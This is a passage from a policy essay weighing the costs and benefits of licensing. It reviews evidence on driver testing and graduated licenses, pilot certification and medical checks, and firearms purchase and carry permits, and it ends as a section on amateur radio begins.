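In other respects the figure is too low. It leaves out traffic delays and injuries that insurance doesn't cover. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic suggest that if uninsured costs follow the same pattern as insured ones, the cost to others in California might be about $11,000 per driver. The figure also counts only costs to other drivers' insurance, so it leaves out harms that the driver's own insurer pays for, such as a pedestrian's broken leg. And the data come from states that already license drivers, while p should be the chance of harm without a license.

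In North Dakota, the estimated cost of one more driver was only $10 a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the same invented costs, a license would fail the break-even test there even if it prevented all the harm. But the estimate is low mainly because the roads are empty and another car seldom gets in anyone's way. An untrained driver could still cause harm in a North Dakota town.

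Whether a license is worth its cost also depends on how much people drive. Saito and colleagues used the same method in Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense as in California, and found a cost of only $248 to $802 per driver. The gap between the two places was much smaller per mile, because Americans drive farther. A license costs about the same however much its holder drives, so it may be worth requiring for someone who drives all day but not for someone who drives once a month.

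Edlin and Karaca-Mandic suggested taxing driving or insurance premiums, or requiring insurers to charge by the mile, so that people would drive less. They did not propose stricter driving tests. Their measures are a sensible response to harm from having more cars on the road, but they would still let an untrained person pay to drive at any time.

### When the most dangerous people ignore the rule

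A license that many people ignore could still be worth its cost. It would prevent less harm, but it would also cost less in total, because people who ignore the rule don't pay for it. If the license deterred nobody, d would be zero and these two effects would offset each other exactly, so q would cancel out. This holds only if the people who comply are about as dangerous as those who don't.

Suppose 90 of 100 drivers comply and each causes an expected loss to others of $500 a year. The other 10 ignore the rule and cause an expected loss of $12,750 each. The average is still $1,725. If the license prevents 20 percent of the harm among those who comply, using the average for their harm gives a gain of about $310 per person, well above the $190 cost. The true gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × $500, or $90, so the license costs more than twice as much as it saves.

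The remedy is to measure p and L among the people who would comply, rather than among everyone. This is hard before a license exists, but some cases are fairly predictable. A person who intends to rob a shop and can buy a gun illegally has little reason to apply for a permit, and a driver who has lost a license for dangerous driving may keep driving without one. A license requirement can still do some good with such people if it lets the police stop an unlicensed driver before a crash. The formula leaves out both this benefit and the cost of the policing.

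## Testing drivers and pilots, and widening their privileges in stages

In the break-even example for driving, the license was worth its cost only if it prevented at least about 12 percent of the harm that drivers do to others. How much it prevents depends partly on what applicants have to prove. An entry test can check whether they know the rules, can handle the machine, and are medically fit. An examiner can ask about stopping distances, watch a candidate reverse around a corner, and check how far away the candidate can read a number plate. It is much harder to find out how the candidate will drive late on a Saturday night with friends in the car.

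### Britain's 32 years of licenses without a test

Britain introduced driver's licenses in 1903 only to identify vehicles and their drivers, according to the government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test*. Applicants paid five shillings at a post office counter, and nobody checked whether they could drive. France had already made a driving test compulsory in 1899, according to *Country Life*. Britain did the same on June 1, 1935, but only for people who had started driving on or after April 1, 1934. About 246,000 people applied for the test in 1935, and 63 percent passed.

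In one year in the mid-1930s, 7,343 people died on Britain's roads, when 2.4 million vehicles were in use. In 2008, 2,538 people died, with 26.5 million vehicles. Deaths per vehicle fell by about 97 percent, but these figures can't show how much the compulsory driving test contributed. The 30 mph limit in towns began in the same year as the test, safety glass became compulsory in 1937, and a legal alcohol limit followed in 1967.

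Britain later added a separate theory test in 1996 and, in 2002, video clips that test whether candidates notice hazards. Since June 1997, new drivers who collect six or more penalty points in their first two years have lost their license and had to pass both the theory and the practical test again.

### The DeKalb County trial

American high schools began offering formal driving courses in the 1930s, and from 1949 the standard course was 30 hours in a classroom and 6 behind the wheel. Promoters produced studies in which the courses cut crashes and deaths by half or more, according to Streetsblog USA's *Does Drivers Ed Really Make Roads Safer* (2025). Many of these studies compared teenagers who chose to take a course with those who didn't. The volunteers were typically safer drivers to begin with (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*,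 2009), so they would have crashed less even without the course.

The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, tried to settle the question with a randomized trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Safety experts rated more than 1,700 driving behaviors by their importance to safety, and the project built a new course around the most important ones. The course gave students over 70 hours of instruction in the classroom, in a simulator, on a closed track and on the road, partly at night. A second, minimal course taught only what students needed to pass the license test, with about 20 hours off the road and one hour on it.

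The researchers recruited students who wanted a license as soon as possible. Within each school, they grouped students of the same sex with similar grades and family backgrounds, and then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- 5,464 students to the long course;
- 5,430 to the minimal course;
- 5,444 to no formal course.

The trial cost more than $4 million, and it was large enough to detect a difference in crash rates of about 15 percent.

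The project's own final report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), found that students from both courses had significantly fewer crashes and violations in their first six months of licensed driving than students who took neither course. But this compares only students who had a license, and the courses affected who got one and when. Students who took a course got their licenses sooner. Students who didn't take one reported driving more once they were licensed, which gave them more opportunities to crash.

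The fair comparison counts every student in the group the researchers assigned them to, whether or not the student went on to drive. Williams and colleagues report that, on that basis, some analyses showed no effect and the most sophisticated ones showed harm. In one of these, from 1986, students assigned to the long course were significantly more likely to crash than students assigned to no course, probably because the course put them on the road earlier. If it also made them better at avoiding crashes, the improvement was too small to make up for the extra driving. The minimal course did at least as well as the long one in every analysis, which is hard to explain if more teaching makes safer drivers.

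Later randomized trials also found no clear reduction in crashes. An Australian trial assigned about 800 young men to one of three kinds of training or to no formal training. The trained men knew more about traffic law and safety but had just as many collisions. A New Zealand trial with 788 students also found no significant difference in crashes. In Sweden, 17-year-olds who had professional lessons as well as practice with their parents crashed more in the first year than those taught only by their parents and less in the second, with no difference overall. The Australian and New Zealand trials were far too small to rule out a modest benefit, because few people crash in any one year.

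Denmark is an exception. It introduced a new compulsory course in 1986, with progressively harder training on the road and at night. Crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers it affected and by 17 percent among drivers aged 25 to 54, whom it did not affect. In an AAA Foundation report comparing 94,342 Oregon teenagers, those who had taken driver education had 4.3 percent fewer collisions and 39.3 percent fewer traffic convictions. The Oregon figures are weaker evidence than a trial because careful teenagers may have been more likely to take the course.

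The DeKalb trial compared ways of preparing for a license, and students in all three groups presumably had to pass Georgia's test before they could drive alone. Its results are therefore a reason to doubt compulsory courses, but they can't show what would happen if a state abolished the test.

### Graduated licenses and less driving

A graduated license widens the holder's privileges in stages as they gain experience. A new driver usually starts with an adult license holder in the car, then drives alone with restrictions, such as no driving late at night and few or no teenage passengers, and finally gets a full license. The stages are meant to let beginners practice where mistakes are less likely to be serious.

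The main summary of the evidence is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. It covers 34 studies of 21 programs, along with two analyses that each covered more than 40 US states. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5 percent in the first year, with a range of 8 to 27 percent across five studies. Injury crashes fell by a median of 21 percent, with a range of 2 to 46 percent. These figures allow for changes in crash rates among drivers whom the programs did not affect.

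None of the studies were randomized trials. Most compared crash rates before and after a law changed, so other changes could account for part of the fall. Teenagers sometimes rushed to get a license just before a program began, which made the first year look better than later ones. The programs and results varied so much that Russell and colleagues did not combine them into a single estimate, and they couldn't determine which restrictions worked best. They also counted only drivers under 20, so the review is not evidence about adult beginners. But crashes fell in every jurisdiction, and most studies that allowed for existing trends also found a fall, so the programs probably caused at least part of it.

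It is less clear how much of the effect comes from learning. The crash rate among teenagers has three parts:

crashes per teenager = (licensed drivers per teenager) × (miles per licensed driver) × (crashes per mile)

Better driving lowers only the last part, while making teenagers wait longer for a license lowers the first. A night curfew can reduce the miles driven, and it can also reduce crashes per mile without anyone driving better, because the remaining miles are safer.

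One study in the review, which counted teenagers injured or killed while riding with a 16-year-old driver, makes it possible to isolate the effect of having fewer licensed drivers. By the program's second year, these casualties had fallen by 41 percent per head of population but by only 23 percent per licensed driver. These figures imply that the number of licensed drivers per head also fell by about 23 percent (0.59 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.77). About half of the improvement therefore came from having fewer 16-year-olds licensed to drive. Much of the rest may have come from the program's limit on passengers, which would leave fewer teenagers in the car to be hurt. In the review's other direct comparisons, reductions were also consistently smaller per licensed driver than per head of population.

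Crashes also fell substantially during the hours when the programs restricted driving. In the one study that adjusted for wider trends in night crashes, such crashes fell by 37 percent among 16-year-olds in the first year, more than twice the median fall for all crashes.

A Louisiana law reduced teenage driving without licensing drivers in stages. From 1993, the state required 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course, which cost several hundred dollars, while those who waited until 16 needed only 6 hours. According to Williams and colleagues, licensing of 15-year-olds fell by about a third and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, but crashes per *licensed* 15-year-old rose. The course seems to have prevented crashes by discouraging teenagers from driving, and there is no sign that it made those who took it safer.

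There is little evidence of lasting improvement. One study in the Cochrane review found that far fewer 21-year-olds involved in fatal crashes had previous speeding convictions in 2002, after graduated licensing began, than in 1997. The 2002 group may have formed better habits, but they had also spent part of their teens under restrictions, which gave them fewer opportunities to be caught speeding.

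Less driving benefits the people a beginner might have hit, but it is also a disadvantage for the beginner, and that counts against the license in the break-even test. Russell and colleagues note that rural areas may be reluctant to adopt an early curfew because it could keep teenagers from working or attending school events. Only three of the 23 programs they examined had a curfew that began before midnight for all drivers.

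The European Union also adopted a directive in October 2025 that requires a probationary period of at least two years for new drivers, with stricter rules or penalties for offenses such as drunk driving. Member countries have about four years to apply it.

### How a pilot's privileges widen

US pilots have had staged privileges for much longer, under Part 61 of the federal aviation regulations. Beginners first fly with an instructor, who can take over the controls. The eCFR's *Solo requirements for student pilots* requires them to pass a knowledge test before their first flight alone. The instructor writes and gives this test, which covers some of the general rules and the behavior and limits of the particular aircraft, according to the FAA's *Student Pilot Training and Limits*. Students must also practice stalls, emergency procedures and landing approaches with a simulated engine failure.

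An instructor who thinks a student pilot is competent endorses the student's logbook for solo flight. The endorsement covers one make and model of aircraft and lasts 90 days, after which the student needs another. This differs from a driving test in that the instructor has watched the student for many hours and the approval expires.

Student pilots who are allowed to fly alone still face limits on where they can go. For repeated flights to another airport within 25 nautical miles, the eCFR requires the instructor to have flown the route both ways with the student, practiced takeoffs and landings there, and endorsed the flights. Before longer trips, the instructor has to review the student's planning. Students may not carry passengers, however many hours they have flown.

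Pilots need at least a recreational, sport or private certificate to carry passengers. An applicant for a private certificate in airplanes must be at least 17, according to the eCFR's *Eligibility requirements*. For a single-engine airplane, the eCFR's *Aeronautical experience* sets a minimum of 40 flight hours, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. The applicant must also pass a written test and a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions on the ground and then watches the applicant fly. A private pilot may not charge passengers more than an equal share of certain flight costs.

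Further privileges usually require more training and another test. A pilot with a single-engine airplane rating must pass another practical test before carrying passengers in a twin-engine airplane or a helicopter. Smaller steps, such as moving to an airplane with a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower, require only training and an instructor's endorsement.

Part 61 also requires pilots to stay in practice. They generally need a review with an instructor every 24 months. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same category and class of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and carrying passengers at night has a separate requirement. A private pilot who falls short can regain this privilege by practicing alone, so, as in the student stage, the pilot takes the risk alone before carrying passengers.

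There is much less evidence on whether these stages work than for graduated driver's licenses. The closest is a comparison of sport pilots with private pilots. Sport pilots can qualify with 20 hours of flight time and need no FAA medical certificate, but they may fly only certain light aircraft. In *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, Norris and Skaggs (2023) matched 2,585 sport pilots with 2,585 private pilots certified in the same month. By the start of 2023, 113 of the sport pilots and 40 of the private pilots had had an accident. After adjustment for age, the sport pilots' risk was 1.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7).

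This does not show that 20 more hours of training would have prevented those accidents, because Norris and Skaggs did not know how much anyone flew, and the two groups flew different aircraft. The risk of an accident with an aircraft-related cause was 2.8 times as high among the sport pilots, so part of the gap probably comes from their aircraft. The lack of a medical check probably does not explain most of the gap, because investigators listed a medical factor in only 5 of the sport pilots' 113 accidents and 2 of the private pilots' 40.

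The FAA has since widened sport pilots' privileges anyway. A rule it issued in July 2025 has allowed them, since that October, to fly larger and faster aircraft, including some with four seats. They may still carry only one passenger.

### What happened when the FAA relaxed the medical check

Most private pilots once needed a third-class medical certificate from an FAA-approved examiner, which they had to renew every five years until they turned 40 and every two years after that. Since May 2017, many have been able to use BasicMed instead, which requires an examination by an ordinary state-licensed doctor and an online course. To qualify, they must have held an FAA medical certificate at some point since July 2006, so new pilots still have to pass the FAA's medical check once.

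*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) compared accidents through the end of 2019. The 28,904 BasicMed pilots had 7.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 7.0 among pilots with third-class certificates. The fatal accident rates were 1.6 and 1.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjustment for age, flight hours and other factors, the odds of an accident were 1.09 times as high under BasicMed, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.30, so a moderate increase is possible. Half of the BasicMed pilots who had an accident had taken an FAA medical exam within about the previous 2.9 years, which may have been too recent for any effect of dropping the exams to show.

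*Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) had less reassuring results. It followed 29,248 BasicMed pilots and an equally large random sample of pilots with third-class certificates. After adjustment for age and earlier medical waivers, BasicMed pilots were 53 percent more likely to die of medical causes. They were three times as likely to die of a heart attack or stroke, the causes most likely to incapacitate a pilot suddenly.

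These deaths could have happened anywhere, and most presumably happened on the ground. They suggest that pilots in worse health moved to BasicMed, perhaps because they expected trouble renewing their FAA certificate. If so, the FAA's medical check detects real differences in health, but those differences rarely cause crashes. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, counted accidents and incidents in both groups from 2017 to 2019. Human error and similar factors caused 2,340 of them, and medical problems caused 17. Even tripling the risk of sudden incapacity would therefore barely change the total.

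Investigators probably miss some medical causes, however. The study *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* linked 5 percent of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015 to health problems that pilots had not reported, and described this as probably an underestimate. Medical checks work badly if applicants can hide disqualifying conditions, and pilots have a strong motive to hide an illness when reporting it could ground them for months.

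The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it had found no difference in accident risk for BasicMed pilots but that they might be more likely to become incapacitated, as AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn't Raised Accident Risk* reported. By then, many pilots relied on the program, and Congress chose to expand it. In November 2024, the FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* raised the aircraft weight limit from 6,000 to 12,500 pounds and the passenger limit from five to six. The accident studies cover only the years before this change, so they can't show whether BasicMed is equally safe in the heavier aircraft.

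The FAA has also eased its ordinary medical rules. In December 2025, it cut the waiting period for pilots who start or change an antidepressant to three months on a stable dose, according to NBAA (2026), the business aviation association. They must then complete the required tests. A few months earlier, the FAA shortened the observation period after cataract surgery, according to General Aviation News. Shorter waits let pilots fly again sooner and may make them more willing to report treatment.

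### A classroom test or limited privileges under supervision

Evidence from driving gives little reason to expect that a course and a written exam would make a new activity much safer, though both are cheap and easy to standardize. The Children's Safety Network's *A Fresh Look at the State of Driver Education in America* reports that NHTSA found driver education prepares students well for the licensing exam but concluded that expecting it to reduce teenage crashes is unrealistic. In the Australian trial, better knowledge of the law did not lead to fewer collisions either.

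A written test can still be useful where people depend on each other to follow the same rules. A driver who doesn't know who has to give way is a danger at junctions, however skillful they are. This supports a short test of essential rules, but it doesn't support requiring a long course first, especially if finishing the course encourages people to start sooner.

The evidence for limited privileges is stronger, at least for teenage drivers. The median fall in crashes was 15.5 percent, but this is the effect of adding stages to an existing license, among 16-year-olds only, and part of it comes from teenagers making fewer trips. It therefore isn't comparable to the 12 percent that the invented break-even example required.

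Much of the benefit comes from reduced exposure, so the choice of which privileges to delay matters a great deal. Restrictions on carrying passengers and driving late at night target particular dangers, while a longer wait for any license also prevents harmless trips. One way to choose is to follow pilot licensing, which lets students fly alone while still learning but carry passengers only after they pass a test with an examiner.

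Stages also give an authority information that a half-hour exam can't. A flight instructor sees how a student handles bad landings and changing weather over several weeks, and can refuse to renew the endorsement. Britain's points rule does something similar with much less supervision, relying on how new drivers behave when they don't know anyone is watching. Both depend on somebody noticing what the beginner does, so a restricted license would lose much of this advantage without an instructor, police or reliable records.

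## Screening out dangerous people: firearms permits

Police who decide on a gun permit mostly need to know whether the applicant is likely to shoot someone. Skill matters much less, because deliberate shootings kill far more people than accidents do. Police can't watch how an applicant behaves in an argument, the way a flight instructor can watch a student for weeks before letting them fly alone, so they have to judge the risk from records of what the applicant has already done. Americans also have a constitutional right to keep and carry guns, which limits what the police may demand.

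### From application to revocation in Connecticut

Since October 1995, Connecticut has required permission to buy a handgun. The simplest form is an eligibility certificate, which lets the holder buy handguns and keep them at home but not carry them in public. A permit to carry also allows purchases.

Applicants for the certificate must be at least 21 and complete a handgun safety course. The 1995 law required eight hours of training, according to Connecticut Public (2015). Applicants then give the state police proof of identity and their fingerprints, which can reveal a conviction under another name. The police search state and federal criminal records and check for disqualifying psychiatric history.

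State law lists the grounds for refusal, which include a felony conviction, certain lesser convictions, a court-ordered stay in a psychiatric hospital within the past five years, and a current protective order in a case involving force or threats. Applicants who have completed the course get the certificate if none of the listed grounds apply.

The police have up to 60 days to decide after they receive the national records check, so a first-time buyer usually can't buy a handgun on impulse, even though handguns have no separate waiting period. Certificate holders can buy more quickly, but the dealer must still get the state police to authorize each sale.

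If the police refuse a permit, they must explain why in writing. The applicant then has 90 days to appeal to a board that includes nominees of the police chiefs' association and of gun owners' groups. If the board also refuses, the applicant can go to court.

The certificate lasts five years. The police must revoke it if something happens that would have disqualified the holder from getting it, such as a felony conviction. The holder must then return the certificate and surrender any handguns or transfer them to someone eligible, usually within two business days, whereas a driver who loses a license can normally keep the car.

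### Britain asks for a reason

In Great Britain, people who want a rifle must persuade the police that they have a good reason for it, such as controlling pests on particular land or shooting at an approved club. Self-defense doesn't count. They must also satisfy the police that they are fit to have a gun and would not endanger the public. Two referees vouch for the applicant, a doctor supplies medical information, and the police usually visit the applicant's home. An applicant can appeal a refusal to a court. Most handguns have been illegal since 1997.

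The Connecticut police need a listed ground to refuse a certificate, but the British police can refuse because of something that never led to a conviction. The British police can therefore stop more dangerous applicants, at the risk of also refusing more harmless ones.

Both approaches can fail. In September 2019, police in Highland Park, Illinois, reported an 18-year-old to the state police after he threatened to kill his family. The state police decided they lacked grounds to refuse him an owner's card and issued one a few months later. In July 2022 he shot seven people dead at a parade. After a man in England assaulted two teenagers, the police took away his shotgun and certificate, but returned both in July 2021. He killed five people in Plymouth the next month. The English police had the power to refuse him but misjudged the risk.

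### What happened in Connecticut and Missouri

Most of the evidence on permits to purchase comes from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Connecticut adopted a permit law in 1995. Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff since 1921, and repealed the requirement in August 2007.

The Connecticut studies use a method called synthetic control. Researchers choose a weighted mix of other states whose death rates tracked Connecticut's before the law, then use that mix's later death rate to estimate what Connecticut's would have been without the law. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated that the law cut firearm homicides by 40 percent over ten years. That meant 444 gun murders instead of an expected 740, according to press coverage cited by the statistician Gelman (2015). Gelman thought the estimate was probably too high, and even the study's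 leader, Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University, had expected a smaller effect.

The choice of comparison states matters a great deal. The journalist VerBruggen (2015) pointed out in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* that "synthetic Connecticut" was mostly Rhode Island, where murders rose sharply just after Connecticut's law took effect. Gun killings were about two thirds of Connecticut's murders, so a 40 percent cut in them should have lowered the total by about 27 percent unless other killings rose. VerBruggen compared the state's murder rate with the national one and saw no obvious drop of that kind. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2015), objected that the study had excluded Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey because they already had permit laws. The objection is reasonable, since states whose laws did not change could still have shown how violence was changing in the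 region.

A later study by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*, followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated a smaller reduction in homicide, of 28 percent. The researchers also applied the method to states that had not changed their laws, to see how often it finds an effect where there is none. According to slides by Webster (2022), none of 32 such states had a larger decline relative to its synthetic control. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but another change specific to Connecticut still could.

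The simplest way to estimate the effect of Missouri's repeal is to subtract the change in neighboring states from the change in Missouri. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) gives average firearm homicide rates per 100,000 people before the repeal (1999–2007) and after it (2008–2016). Missouri's rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1, while the rate in its eight neighbors rose from 4.2 to 4.4. The estimated effect is (6.1 − 4.7) − (4.4 − 4.2) = 1.2, or about 24 percent more than the 4.9 expected without the repeal. The first study of the repeal, which had data only to 2010, estimated a 22 percent increase.

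The subtraction is misleading if the recession that began around the time of the repeal affected violent states differently from peaceful ones. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore used data from before the study period to split the neighbors into states with higher firearm homicide rates than Missouri and states with lower rates. The estimated increase was 27 percent when they compared Missouri with the higher-rate states and 17 percent when they compared it with the lower-rate states. If the recession's effect rose or fell steadily with a state's level of violence, the true effect should lie between the two, apart from chance variation. That range amounts to roughly 55 to 80 extra deaths a year in a state of about six million people.

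McCourt and colleagues used synthetic control for Missouri too, and estimated a much larger rise in gun homicides, 47 percent. Their data ran only a year longer than those of Hasegawa and colleagues, so most of the difference presumably comes from the method and the comparison states. They also found that homicides *without* a gun rose by 18 percent, which a gun permit law should hardly affect. If whatever caused that rise increased gun homicides in the same proportion, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25 percent (1.47 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.25). This correction is rough, but the result agrees well with the simpler studies.

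| Law change | Study | Years after the change | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Rudolph and colleagues | To 2005 | −40% | not studied |
| | Crifasi and colleagues | First ten years | not studied | −15% |
| | McCourt and colleagues | To 2017 | −28% | −33% |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Webster and colleagues | To 2010 | +22% | not studied |
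| | Hasegawa and colleagues | To 2016 | +17% to +27% | not studied |
| | Crifasi and colleagues | To 2012 | not studied | +16% |
| | McCourt and colleagues | To 2017 | +47% | +24% |

The suicide estimates are less certain. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reports that Crifasi and colleagues, using a second method, found a similar fall in Connecticut but not the rise in Missouri. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry, 2026) describes an analysis published that year, which linked handgun permit laws to a firearm suicide rate only 7 percent lower.

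### How strong the evidence is

RAND, a research organization, has been reviewing the evidence on US gun laws since 2018. It rates the evidence for each effect, from weakest to strongest, as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the latest edition, from January 2026, found limited evidence that permits to purchase reduce total homicides, firearm homicides and mass shootings, although RAND (2026) says it is now more confident about the effect on homicides. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told The Trace that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective.

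One reason for caution is that few of the 50 states have changed their laws, and homicides are rare enough that a state's rate fluctuates from year to year. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, explain that studies with so little data can miss real effects, and that the statistically significant effects they do find may be exaggerated or even in the wrong direction.

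States also tend to pass several gun laws close together. Connecticut's 1995 package raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21, and a 1999 state law let police seize guns from people who seemed dangerous. Part of the estimated fall in suicides by 2017 may therefore be due to the seizure law.

When Missouri repealed its permit law, it also adopted a Stand Your Ground law, which expanded the right to use deadly force in self-defense. Hasegawa and colleagues found that, of the 16 other states that passed similar laws within a few years, only Oklahoma had a larger estimated rise in firearm homicide than Missouri, and only with one of the two comparison groups. The Stand Your Ground law may well explain some of Missouri's rise, but probably not all of it. They also checked whether the rise came from the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and found that firearm homicide had already risen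 more in Missouri than in either comparison group by 2013.

Results from other states are mixed. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) found that hospital admissions for gunshot injuries fell by 32 percent after Maryland adopted a handgun license in 2013 and rose by 36 percent after Missouri repealed its license. It found no significant change after Michigan partly repealed its law in 2012. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looked at people aged 15 to 24 and found fewer gun deaths after Connecticut's law but mixed results in Maryland and Michigan.

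Webster co-authored all the Connecticut and Missouri studies in the table, so more work by other researchers would help. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found lower firearm homicide rates where buyers needed a permit, but not where the law only required a background check on every sale. According to the gun-rights magazine TheGunMag, the study estimated that rates were 18 percent lower under laws that require a permit for all firearms, with a confidence interval from 2 to 32 percent.

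Some gun-rights advocates reject RAND's reviews because of who pays for them. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Williams points out that the money comes from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that Williams calls anti-gun. But the source of the money doesn't show an error in any of the studies, and a funder trying to buy a favorable rating would probably want a stronger one than "limited".

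On balance, the evidence suggests that permits to purchase prevent some gun homicides. The 17 to 27 percent estimate for Missouri seems more believable than the 40 and 47 percent figures. These estimates also include the effects of people who ignored the permit law, because they come from comparisons of whole states.

### Bruen and official discretion

States have also differed in how much discretion they give officials over permits to carry a gun in public. Under a "shall-issue" law, officials must give a permit to anyone who meets fixed criteria, which may include training and a background check (The Trace, 2023). Under a "may-issue" law, they could turn down a person who met all the criteria.

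New York had a may-issue law. To get an unrestricted permit to carry a handgun, applicants had to show "proper cause", which the state's courts interpreted as a special need for self-protection. Living in a dangerous area was not enough. Two men who had received only restricted permits challenged the law, and in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) the US Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

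Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Second Amendment protects an ordinary person's right to carry a handgun in public for self-defense. If everyone has that right, an official can't reserve it for people who need it more than their neighbors do. The majority pointed out that nobody has to prove a special need before exercising other constitutional rights, such as free speech.

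The ruling also changed how courts judge gun laws. Lower courts had often weighed a law's burden on gun owners against its benefit to public safety. Since *Bruen*, the government has had to show that a law fits the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". A license could therefore pass a break-even test easily and still be unconstitutional. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that courts should be able to consider the harm guns do, and that judges are poorly equipped to settle historical disputes.

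The majority did not object to shall-issue permits, which 43 states then had by its count. It said these permits could help ensure that people who carry guns are law-abiding and responsible, but warned that long waits or very high fees could still violate the right to carry. The 43 included Connecticut, even though officials there may refuse a permit to someone who isn't a "suitable person". The Court understood that standard to exclude only people whose conduct had shown they couldn't be trusted with a gun.

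Since then, courts have mostly upheld permits with fixed criteria. Maryland requires handgun buyers to give fingerprints, take a four-hour course and wait up to 30 days for a license. A panel of three federal appeals judges struck down these requirements in 2023, but the full court reversed that decision by 14 votes to 2 in 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025. In March 2025, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the state's current license for visitors who carry guns. The same day, it ruled against an earlier version that let officials refuse a qualified visitor.

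Officials still have some discretion to judge character. New York now requires applicants for a carry license to have "good moral character", meaning the temperament and judgment to have a gun without endangering anyone. A federal appeals court declined to block this requirement, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in April 2025. The appeals court did block a rule requiring applicants to list their social media accounts.

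There is some evidence that limiting officials' discretion over carry permits leads to more deaths. Napoletano reports that RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase homicides and violent crime. Degli Esposti and colleagues summarize an analysis of 33 states that found violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher ten years after such laws took effect, though a published reply questioned whether that result was robust. The Washington Times (2023) reported that RAND predicted a 3 percent rise in firearm death rates in the states whose laws *Bruen* affected, which would add more than 150 deaths a year nationally. These estimates don't show how well officials identify dangerous applicants, because discretionary permits also reduced the number of people carrying guns.

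### Why many states dropped carry permits

In 1980, the vast majority of states either issued no permits for concealed guns or left the decision to officials, according to *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?* (VerBruggen, 2022). By 2024, 29 states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit. People with felony convictions still may not have guns, but nobody checks for convictions before a person starts carrying, so this arrangement is close to authorization by rule.

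Supporters say that armed citizens deter crime, and that permits mostly burdened people who were not dangerous, because criminals never applied for them. Opponents reply that more guns in public turn more arguments into shootings. VerBruggen's Manhattan Institute article notes that people who carry guns also sometimes leave them in unlocked cars, where thieves can take them. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* adds that without permits, police have more trouble telling who is carrying legally, and many police officials have opposed dropping them.

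Most research has grouped laws that abolish permits with shall-issue laws, and has generally found that looser rules on carrying guns increase violent crime. The Rockefeller Institute points out that this grouping limits what the research can show about states that drop permits.

### When the licensed activity is also a right

Many gun owners object that a permit requirement makes a right depend on police approval. A delay can also leave someone unprotected when they most need a gun. TheGunMag answered Siegel's findings with the case of Carol Bowne, a New Jersey woman whose former boyfriend killed her outside her home in June 2015 while she was waiting for a gun permit. She had a restraining order against him and had applied for the permit that April. State law gave the police 30 days to decide. Fees and training requirements are also hardest on people with little money or time, and officials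 have used their discretion to discriminate. In 1956, Alabama authorities refused Martin Luther King Jr. a permit to carry a gun after someone bombed his home.

Supporters of licensing reply that the right has never extended to everyone, and that the police need a way to identify people who are barred from having a gun before one is sold to them. *The Legal and Empirical Case for Firearm Purchaser Licensing* (2021) argues that a license to purchase is among the most effective gun laws a state can pass, and discusses how to design one with racial justice in mind. Giffords also puts licensing at the top of its list of policies, although it cites the 40 percent estimate for Connecticut without the later, lower one. Supporters can also point out that a permit with fixed criteria delays qualified buyers but doesn't stop them.

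Bowne's case is a strong argument against slow permits, but a weaker one against permits in general. A state can give priority to applicants who face a specific threat, and let them buy a gun if the police miss the deadline. This would reduce the danger of waiting, but it would also let some people buy guns before the police had finished checking them.

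## Making someone answerable for an unattended radio station

Of the four licensed activities, amateur radio has the most direct rules on machines that act with nobody present. An amateur station can transmit all night while its owner is asleep, whereas a gun does nothing until somebody picks it up. A licensed person must answer for the station even when it is unattended.

### Harm to a shared resource

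Unlike a crash or a shooting, interference usually damages nothing and ends when one of the stations stops transmitting. But a radio band is a shared resource that any user can spoil for the rest.

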